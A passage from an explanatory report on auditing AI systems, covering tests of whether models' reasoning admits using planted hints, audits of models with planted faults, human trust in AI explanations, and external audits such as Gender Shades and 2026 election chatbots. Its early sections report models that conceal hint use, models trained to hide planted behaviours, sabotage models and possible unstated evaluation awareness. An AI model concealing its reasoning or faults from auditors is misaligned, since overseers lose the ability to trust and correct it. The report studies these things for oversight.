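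When Anthropic ran such tests in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, in 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

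How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a stolen answer key in 79 per cent of cases, a professor's opinion in 54 per cent, and a claim that they had given the same answer before in 36 per cent. The models' reasoning is therefore a poor guide to whether they are agreeing with someone who seems to be an authority, which is one of the more common faults of chatbots.

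These percentages depend heavily on the scorer, as safety scores do, so a company that advertised a single figure for how faithful its model's reasoning is would give customers little information. Young's main scorer was an AI model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A different procedure, which first searched for telltale phrases, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent and raised the rate for the professor's opinion from 54 to 97 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh of 12 under the first scorer and top under the second. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgment.

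Most users see less of a model's output than the auditor does. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87 per cent of the time but in their final answers only 29 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time and never in its answers.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 specially trained models with the originals and found clear traces of the training in their internal activity, even on unrelated text. It describes these traces as artificially strong. A tool that does well on planted faults may only be detecting these traces.

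*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this suspicion on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Google's Gemma 3 27B said that a piece of code produced random numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. The model had been misled by the code's labels for its two inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers relabelled them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

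Karvonen and colleagues used an automated procedure to collect thousands of such cases. They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour, with or without one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. All three tools had helped auditors find planted faults, but none improved the agent's predictions, even when the researchers changed the agent, the settings and the instructions.

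Their explanation is that a planted fault stands out. If a model has a secret word, for example, that word is active inside it even when nobody has mentioned it. A natural mistake is usually caused by something in the prompt, which the tools list with everything else there without connecting it to the mistake. One tool's output stated the cause outright for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that mattered. Hint tests may mislead in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method for making reasoning more faithful that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

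The procedure that produced the right answers was to change the prompt, run the model again and count the results, at a cost of one or two dollars a case. An auditor who can do this has little need for the internal tools, but it isn't always possible. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and no clean change of prompt would settle whether it had. The tools failed on easier questions, which is a reason to be cautious about their findings on this one.

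Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to admit to their behaviour, whereas developers do not train an ordinary loan model to conceal its use of address history. The best AuditBench score, 59 per cent, therefore does not estimate the share of real faults that audits find, which could be higher or lower. The design is much better for comparing tools on the same models, though even those comparisons changed with how the models were trained.

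These tests also don't cover what happens after the auditor names the fault. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor wrote that he would "try hard to block broad deployment" of the saboteurs, but the test was a game, so he did not have to persuade a product manager. Taylor and colleagues' retraining removed faults that the auditors could not reliably locate, which suggests that a company could sometimes repair a model without being sure what is wrong with it. Models with planted faults would suit a proper test of repair, because the researchers know exactly which behaviour should disappear, and the AuditBench models are already public.

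## Experiments on how explanations change people's trust

Most people who see an explanation of an AI system's output are deciding whether to accept that output, as a loan officer, doctor or customer might, rather than auditing the system. To study how explanations affect these decisions, researchers give people a series of cases with advice from an AI system, randomly choose who also sees explanations, and compare the decisions. Results vary, but a common finding is that explanations lead people to follow the advice more often without helping them notice when it is wrong.

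### What the experiments measure

Researchers use four main measures:

- stated trust, which people report in a questionnaire;
- agreement, the share of decisions that match the system's advice;
- the share of correct advice that people follow;
- the share of wrong advice that people override.

The last two have to be read together. Suppose the loan model gives the right advice in 80 of 100 cases. One officer follows 90 per cent of the right advice and 90 per cent of the wrong advice. She follows the model in 72 of the cases where it is right and overrides it in 2 where it is wrong, so she makes 74 correct decisions. Her colleague also follows the model in 72 of the cases where it is right, but he overrides it in 14 of the 20 where it is wrong, so he makes 86 correct decisions. He agrees with the model less often (78 times, against 90) and might report less trust in it, but he uses it much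 better.

Stated trust can mislead partly because people don't always know what has influenced them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. AI suggestions changed their prescriptions, but adding a simple explanation did not increase the effect. How useful the doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced them.

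In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 people made diagnoses with a conversational AI system that presented its explanations in four formats. The format affected how much they trusted the system but had no significant effect on their accuracy. Their trust also varied with the system's reliability, so it was partly warranted, but a designer could have changed it by changing only the format.

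*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues for judging reliance by people's decisions in individual cases. Stated trust is still worth measuring because it may affect whether people agree to use a system, but it can't show whether they use it well.

### Irrelevant detail about a discriminatory model

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether accurate but useless information can make people trust an untrustworthy model. Their model predicts that every Black man who graduates from law school will fail the bar exam and that every other graduate will pass. On data about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, it is right 93.7 per cent of the time, whereas predicting a pass for everybody would be right 94.8 per cent of the time.

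The researchers recruited participants online and analysed the answers of 83 people, who each judged whether eight candidates would pass. Everybody saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a few facts about the model's origin, including the name of the prestigious university where it was developed. One group of 28 saw nothing else, a second group of 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy, and a third group of 28 saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. All of this was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

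| | The two groups with less information | The group with the most information |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| Wrongly followed the model, as a share of errors | 75.3% | 89.3% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (questionnaire score) | 26.4 | 34.2 |

Stated trust averaged 25.3 in the group with the most information and 16.8 in the group with the least. The middle group, at 20.1, did not differ significantly from either.

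Of the 28 people shown the least information, 12 mentioned possible problems with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. This group was also the most likely to say that important information was missing. It rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 in both other groups. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. One participant called the model fair because "it has no racial or gender bias." Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions, although three people partly did.

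The extra trust wasn't warranted, because all three groups judged the same model and the increase came from the additional information on the screen. But the experiment didn't include a fair model, so it can't show whether participants would have trusted a better model more.

The sample was small. Twelve of 28 is 43 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 27 to 61 per cent. The participants were members of the public judging eight invented decisions, and professionals who review real candidates might be more careful. The researchers also added several kinds of detail at once, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

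A more important limit is that Correll and colleagues chose the details to mislead participants. For the three similar candidates, for example, they showed the real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model fails every Black man. This is closer to fairwashing than to ordinary clutter. No group saw a useful explanation, such as a chart showing that only race and gender affected the output. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a company could mislead people with accurate explanations, but weaker evidence about explanations designed in good faith.

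### Explanations that showed the flaw

In an earlier trial, published in JAMA in 2023, the explanations did point to what was wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues surveyed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the descriptions came with AI predictions, some from deliberately biased models.

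Clinicians' baseline diagnostic accuracy was 73 per cent, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary from a US health agency. Biased AI predictions seriously reduced that accuracy. Explanations of these predictions highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But they did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the researchers' own university.

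To benefit from such an explanation, a clinician has to look at it, realise that bone density has nothing to do with the diagnosis, and then discount the prediction. The trial used written cases, and clinicians might take more care with real patients, though they would also have less time.

Many people may not read AI explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which participants predicted whether university students would drop out. They made a choice, saw an AI suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation asking the reader to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87 per cent missed the instruction.

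They had little reason to read that explanation, because the case was easy and the AI agreed with them. More generally, though, participants spent only about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own choice. An explanation is therefore a weak defence against a prejudice that the user shares with the model. A loan officer who already thinks young applicants are unreliable will tend to agree with a model that marks them down, and won't study the explanation that could have shown her why it did so.

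### Following more advice without judging it better

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured separately how people treat correct and wrong AI advice. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave them advice from a model that was right in 75 per cent of cases. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

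The share of correct decisions follows from these figures:

0.75 × (correct advice followed) + 0.25 × (wrong advice overridden)

This gives about 62.4 per cent without explanations and 65.4 per cent with them. People made better decisions because they followed an adviser that was right more often than they were, not because they could tell its good advice from its bad. If they had always followed it, they would have been right 75 per cent of the time.

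Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two further AI verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. The extra verdicts raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.8 to 74.7 per cent, but lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. An experiment that reported only accuracy would have counted this as a success for explanations, but whether the extra verdicts help depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, the verdicts would make their decisions worse once the AI was right less than about 55 per cent of the time.

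When the extra verdicts agreed with each other, seeing them cut the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made no difference. But agreement was not evidence that the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. One group saw explanations of each verdict, another saw explanations of how certain the system was, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. The explanations did not increase overreliance on the system.

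| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in how participants used the verdicts were not statistically significant. Participants still rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the bare restatement, which is another reason not to judge explanations by how much people like them.

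Unlike in the other experiments, people could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the screen. Almost two-thirds opened both for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. This access may have protected them from misleading explanations, but the experiment cannot confirm this because every group had the documents. People could also easily avoid a decision by choosing "Do more research", an option that a loan officer with a queue of applicants may not have.

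### Where explanations improved decisions

*Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019) reports clear benefits from explanations. Online workers sorted book descriptions into nine categories and labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Some saw only the text, while others saw it with three words highlighted, chosen by one of two methods for explaining a model's prediction. None of the workers saw the prediction itself.

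With the more effective method, accuracy on the film reviews rose from 78.0 to 84.5 per cent, and the average time per review fell from 8.9 to 6.7 seconds. On the books, accuracy rose from 61.7 to 65.9 per cent and the time fell from 8.7 to 8.1 seconds. Highlighting random words did not help, so the benefit came from the words the method chose.

Schmidt and Biessmann combined speed and accuracy by dividing the amount of information the workers' labels carried about the true labels by the average time taken. This rate rose 113 per cent on the film reviews, from 0.028 to 0.060 bits per second, and 19 per cent on the books. Schmidt and Biessmann describe the larger gain as more than doubling "audit productivity", but the workers were labelling texts, not looking for faults in a model. The result is better evidence that explanations speed up routine work than that they help auditors.

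They also devised a measure of excessive trust:

trust coefficient = (information shared with the model's predictions) / (information shared with the true labels)

A coefficient above 1 means that workers' answers match the model more closely than they match the truth. On the film reviews, it was 0.71 without highlights and 1.22 with the method that improved accuracy more. The other method raised accuracy only to 81.7 per cent, but its coefficient was 0.96. The explanations that helped most therefore also drew people towards the model's mistakes. On the books, the coefficient stayed below 1 with both methods.

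Later experiments with other tasks also found benefits. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, asked 4,302 members of the public to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. Most such experiments have far fewer participants. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), 58 people did better after seeing explanations than before, with a medium effect (a standardised difference of 0.425), but some of the improvement could have come from looking at each case a second time.

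Researchers can also train explanations to help people decide. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this to help people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. People who saw only the text were right 50.2 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Accuracy was 63.8 per cent with explanations trained on records of human decisions. None of the five other kinds of explanation got people above 50 per cent on the AI-written texts.

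In the same study, an AI model standing in for the participants reached 76.4 per cent accuracy with untrained explanations, while real people's accuracy was still close to chance. A developer who tested explanations only on simulated users would have badly overestimated their value.

### Reviews and meta-analyses

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a statistically significant, moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. This supports the common belief that explanations build trust, but it doesn't show that the trust is warranted, since Correll and colleagues' experiment would also count as a positive result.

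Results for performance are less encouraging. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but showing explanations with the AI's predictions worked no better than showing the predictions alone. They also cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. The experiment was one of only eight studies in the review, about 16 per cent, rated as having a low risk of bias.

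Raees and Papangelis's review covers explanations and other attempts to improve reliance. Seven of its studies found positive effects, five found negative effects and six found no explicit effect. These counts don't reflect the size of each study or of its effect, but they give little reason to expect that adding an explanation will improve reliance by default. All but two of the 22 studies used novices, so there is little evidence on experts.

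### Showing confidence and deciding first

A system can also show how likely it is to be right. In *Show me the evidence*, people used 62.6 per cent of the verdicts with high certainty scores and 46.5 per cent of those with low scores. The scores affected decisions far more than either kind of explanation did.

But the researchers had balanced the claims so that correct and wrong verdicts appeared at both levels of certainty. For these eight claims, the score people were responding to was no guide to whether a verdict was right. Responding this way would be useful if the scores were calibrated, but it would be harmful if the system were most certain when it was wrong. Mishra and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which showing people uncertainty, or how likely the advice was to be correct, did help them tell good advice from bad. Wording also has an effect. *Is That Clear?* (2026)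 cites a finding that people rely less on a language model's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, though this is an improvement only if the answers are wrong.

Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and others in which this and similar designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although participants liked them less. Spillner and colleagues also cite a study by Green and Chen in which people and AI performed better together when people decided first.

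Asking people to decide before they see the AI's suggestion does not solve the problem by itself. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants were right 65.5 per cent of the time before seeing the suggestion and 72.3 per cent afterwards, which was about as accurate as the AI alone. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 48 per cent of cases where it was right and 34 per cent where it was wrong. Written explanations made people without experience of AI switch much more often, whether the AI was right (77 per cent of cases) or wrong (73 per cent). People who had spent longer on their first choice were also less likely to change it, so deciding first may lead them to reject good advice.

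An organisation could also collect human and AI judgments independently and then combine them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this procedure with giving people AI advice with explanations. Across 16 comparisons covering 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people, the independent procedure was more accurate in 11. It did worse on deceptive hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1 per cent of the time and so had little to contribute.

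None of these methods can replace finding out whether the advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a consistently unhelpful model still changed people's minds 61 per cent of the time when they were unsure of their own answers. The rate fell to 21 per cent, which was not clearly above chance, only when people were very confident and had feedback showing that the model kept being wrong. Loan officers rarely get such feedback about refusals. If an officer follows the model and turns down someone who would have repaid, she never learns that it was a mistake.

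### When people can check the answer

Explanations seem most useful when they give people something they can check, or information they didn't have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments to estimate how much each explanation could add to what people already knew. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts. They barely helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained almost nothing that readers couldn't see for themselves. Schmidt and Biessmann's workers improved at a similar task, though, perhaps because they spent only a few seconds on each review and the highlights showed them where to look.

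Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations did not help people spot wrong advice because they described how the AI had reached its verdict and gave no further evidence about the car. In the fact-checking experiment, however, people could compare the explanation with the documents. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." *Is That Clear?* cites Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations increased reliance on a language model, while sources helped people reject its wrong answers.

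Sources also have to be easy to check, because a citation can make an answer look well supported even if nobody opens it. *Show me the evidence* cites earlier studies in which only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on the links an AI system gave them, whereas nearly everybody opened documents that were already on the screen.

In the loan example, the explanation "you have lived at your address for only four months" lets the applicant check whether the bank has the right date for his move. If he has lived there for four years, he can prove it and ask for a new decision. But neither he nor the loan officer can tell from the explanation whether people who moved recently are less likely to repay. Checking that requires repayment records for many borrowers, including some whom the bank would normally have refused.

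## External audits of systems in public use

A loan officer or a refused applicant sees too few cases to tell whether a model treats people unfairly. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups can collect many cases from a product already in use and look for patterns, without the developer's cooperation. These external audits have found serious faults in commercial systems. There is less evidence on whether companies then repair the faults, and the best-known study of that question lacks some of the figures needed to answer it.

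### Ways of collecting the evidence

The simplest method is to send a system matched queries, which are identical except for one detail. Suppose a consumer group submits 400 pairs of invented applications to a bank's online loan checker. In each pair, one applicant has lived at his address for four years and the other for four months. The checker accepts both applicants in 280 pairs and neither in 70. In the other 50, it accepts only the settled applicant 42 times and only the recent mover 8 times. If address history made no difference, those 50 pairs should divide about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven in about one in a million such audits.

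The group can conclude that address history affects the bank's decisions. It can't tell how many real people the bank refused a loan for this reason, because it invented the applicants. It also can't tell whether recent movers are worse at repaying.

Matched queries work less well on systems that respond to a person's past behaviour, such as news feeds. Auditors of these systems often use simulated users, which are accounts run by a scripted program that might, for example, click only on conservative news. With chatbots, auditors can sometimes just add a line to the prompt describing the user. An MIT team collected 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 US election and found that the answers changed when such lines were added, according to Fortune (2025). Simulated users can show that a system treats two profiles differently, but few real people behave like the scripts.

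Auditors can also use data donated by real users, who hand over a record of what a system showed them. Diakopoulos considers this more realistic than simulation. But volunteers may differ from other users, and the auditor can't change one detail at a time. If young donors received worse loan offers than older ones, the cause might be their age or their incomes.

Auditors can also analyse the records of an organisation that uses the system, if it agrees to share them. This is often the only way to compare the system's scores with what later happened to people. Medical records suit this comparison better than a bank's loan records because they include diagnoses and blood tests even for patients the algorithm did not select, whereas loan records cover only people who received loans.

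### Gender Shades

The most famous external audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested programs that label a photographed face as male or female. It covered products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. The products have changed since, so the results are out of date, but many later audits have followed the same approach.

Buolamwini and Gebru found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6 per cent of the test faces in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2 per cent of those in another existing set. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 per cent of IJB-A. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range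 of skin colour.

Three people labelled each face for gender and rated its skin type on a six-point scale from dermatology, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. They used only two genders because the products did. The table gives the share of each group that each product mislabelled.

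| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everybody | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

An overall error rate depends on who is in the test set. If Microsoft's product had had these error rates on a set with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall rate would have been about 2.2 per cent, and nobody would have had much reason to look further.

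Photo quality can't fully explain the errors, even if the African portraits were worse photographs overall. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and consistent and about a fifth of the members had lighter skin. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else.

IBM's product also gave a confidence score with each label. The scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and mostly between about 0.75 and 1 for darker-skinned women, although the product labelled only 65 per cent of those women correctly. A customer who relied on the scores would have had some warning of these errors, but would still have overestimated the product's accuracy for darker-skinned women.

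### Whether publicity caused the repairs

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three products in August 2018, using the same faces. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The follow-up also covered Amazon and the smaller American firm Kairos, neither of which the first audit had named.

| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everybody, 2017 | Everybody, 2018 |
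|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

The number of darker-skinned women that Microsoft's product mislabelled fell from about 56 to about four, out of roughly 270. IBM halved its error rate for this group, but its product still mislabelled one in six.

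It is harder to show that the companies made these repairs because of the publicity. That would require comparing the improvement at the named companies with that at the others over the same period, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's product had mislabelled 60 per cent of darker-skinned women that year, it would have improved by nearly as much as Face++'s without anyone naming the company. The sample was also only five companies, and Buolamwini and Gebru had not picked the first three at random. They chose Microsoft and IBM partly because both had invested heavily in this technology, so these companies may have been about to improve their products anyway.

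Still, the figures suggest that naming companies helped. In 2018 the unnamed companies' error rates for darker-skinned women were within the range of the named companies' rates a year earlier, as one would expect if the unnamed companies had done little in the meantime. Company size doesn't explain the difference, since Amazon had as much money to spend as Microsoft.

The first audit also gave companies useful information, because anyone could download the test faces, so a private letter with the same faces and results might have produced the same repairs. But Amazon and Kairos had access to the same paper and faces, and their products still did badly, so information alone was apparently not enough. The study is fairly good evidence that public naming speeds up repair, but it can't show by how much.

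### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Buolamwini and Gebru could only guess at why the products failed. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to a hospital's records, so they could go further. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), they studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra-care programmes. Algorithms of this type affected millions of people.

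The algorithm was supposed to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is a tempting substitute for need because, as Obermeyer told Scientific American, it is "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone has." But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores.

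The researchers had the scores, diagnoses, test results and costs of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. In a simulation that removed this gap, the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

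An auditor who tested only whether the algorithm did its stated job would have missed the fault, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. This is a failure of construct validity, as when a benchmark doesn't measure what its name suggests. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with illness, which was in the hospital's records but not in the algorithm's output.

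Once the researchers knew the cause of the bias, they could test a repair. The company that made the algorithm confirmed the bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This version reduced the disparity, measured as the number of extra chronic conditions Black patients had at a given score, by 84 per cent. The audit went further towards a repair than most do, although the result came from historical data and doesn't show how many more Black patients later received extra care.

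### Chatbots before the 2026 US elections

Several groups tested how chatbots answered voters' questions before the midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the largest test with published figures. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned a consultancy to question seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine. By late October the consultancy had collected 151,872 answers covering 63 close races. It used Google's autocomplete suggestions word for word as its questions, so that they would resemble what voters type.

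In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9 per cent could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. The products failed to answer 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish and 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

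In announcing these results, Gardner did not say whether the consultancy had questioned the chatbots on their websites or through a developer interface, which lets programmers send text directly to a model. The interface is the easiest way to ask thousands of questions, but a website can add instructions, filters, search tools and warnings that the interface leaves out. Companies do much of their election work through these additions. In February 2024, Anthropic announced a trial in which its chatbot would respond to election questions with a pop-up directing users to a voting information site, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. An auditor using only the developer interface would not see such a pop-up. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a more recent feature that adds registration deadlines and polling places from the nonprofit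 Democracy Works to ChatGPT.

An auditor who wants to know what an AI system tells voters has to test the product voters use, with its default settings. If she can collect enough answers only through the developer interface, she can also put a sample of the same questions to the website on the same days and publish both sets of answers. If she asked 300 questions by each route and found error rates of 33 and 25 per cent, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

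Results from the developer interface still matter because other companies build apps on it, and a voter who uses one of those apps may get the model without the safeguards on the developer's own website.

For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) of *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 guides. The chatbots failed to give an address's congressional district 48 per cent of the time. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. These errors occurred even though OpenAI and Anthropic had advertised partnerships to supply reliable election information.

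Error rates from different tests are hard to compare. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a May study by Forum AI in which nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Gardner reports a rate of 5.1 per cent for clear factual errors across all of her organisation's questions. The chatbots may have improved between May and October, but the two tests also used different products, questions and definitions of an error. Both figures are more useful for comparing chatbots within the same test than for estimating how often chatbots in general mislead voters.

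Auditors also need to know the right answers, which sometimes nobody knows yet. On 20 October the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the firm's polls had appeared in AI answers about 15 races. Major news organisations had used the same polls, so an auditor who checked those answers a week before the admission would probably have marked them as well sourced.

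Finally, external auditors don't know how often people ask the questions in their tests, although Anthropic has this information for its own product. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), based on 250,000 conversations from one week, reports that about 0.51 per cent of US conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for. An external auditor can measure how often Claude gets a voting deadline wrong, but needs a more detailed breakdown of these figures to estimate how many voters received a wrong deadline. At present, auditors can't check the company's figures independently.

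### Changes after the test

Audit findings go out of date when a company changes its product, and the products in Gardner's study changed while it was running. Over the whole period they cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites, but in October they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media. OpenAI announced that its Democracy Works feature was live on 20 October, less than a week before Gardner published her figures. Answers collected before that date can't show whether the feature made ChatGPT more accurate.

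Repeating the test is the obvious remedy. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that policymakers and the public need continuous monitoring to understand how AI systems affect politics. Chara Podimata, who worked on the MIT study, wants researchers to repeat such studies at every US election. Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up was valuable because nobody outside the companies could have measured the improvement without a second test.

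Outsiders usually can't see what caused a fault, which makes it harder to tell whether a repair has removed it. Chatbots cite their sources, so Schaul and Duncan could trace many errors to websites that had wrong information and also appeared to be AI-generated. Buolamwini and Gebru had less evidence, because none of the three companies disclosed what data it had trained its product on. They suggested that the data included too few faces like those of the women the products mislabelled, but only the companies could check this.

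A company may also fix only the cases that an auditor tested, which Casper and colleagues describe as a danger of black-box audits. The faces in *Gender Shades* were posed portraits of politicians, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected error rates to be higher on everyday photographs. Microsoft's 1.5 per cent error rate therefore doesn't show how well its new version handled a photograph of a darker-skinned woman in a dim street. The faces were public, so a company could have adjusted its product to them, although there is no evidence that any of the three did. Similarly, OpenAI could remove the imaginary Missouri race from ChatGPT's answers but leave similar mistakes about other states.

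Auditors can guard against this by keeping some of their questions secret. Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 voting questions, finds that a chatbot gets 14 per cent wrong, and publishes half of the questions. If the error rate later falls to 3 per cent on the published questions but only to 12 per cent on the secret ones, the company has mostly corrected individual answers, and voters will keep getting wrong answers to other questions.

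## Audits required by law: New York City's hiring rule

External auditors can rarely test hiring software, because employers run it on private job applications. A law can make employers give an auditor the data. New York City passed such a law, Local Law 144, in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the world's first requirement for bias audits of commercial algorithms. There is little evidence so far that the law has made hiring fairer, mainly because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them and don't have to act on the audit results.

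### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify job applicants or candidates for promotion. It applies to screening at any stage, not just the final decision. It doesn't apply to software that looks for potential applicants.

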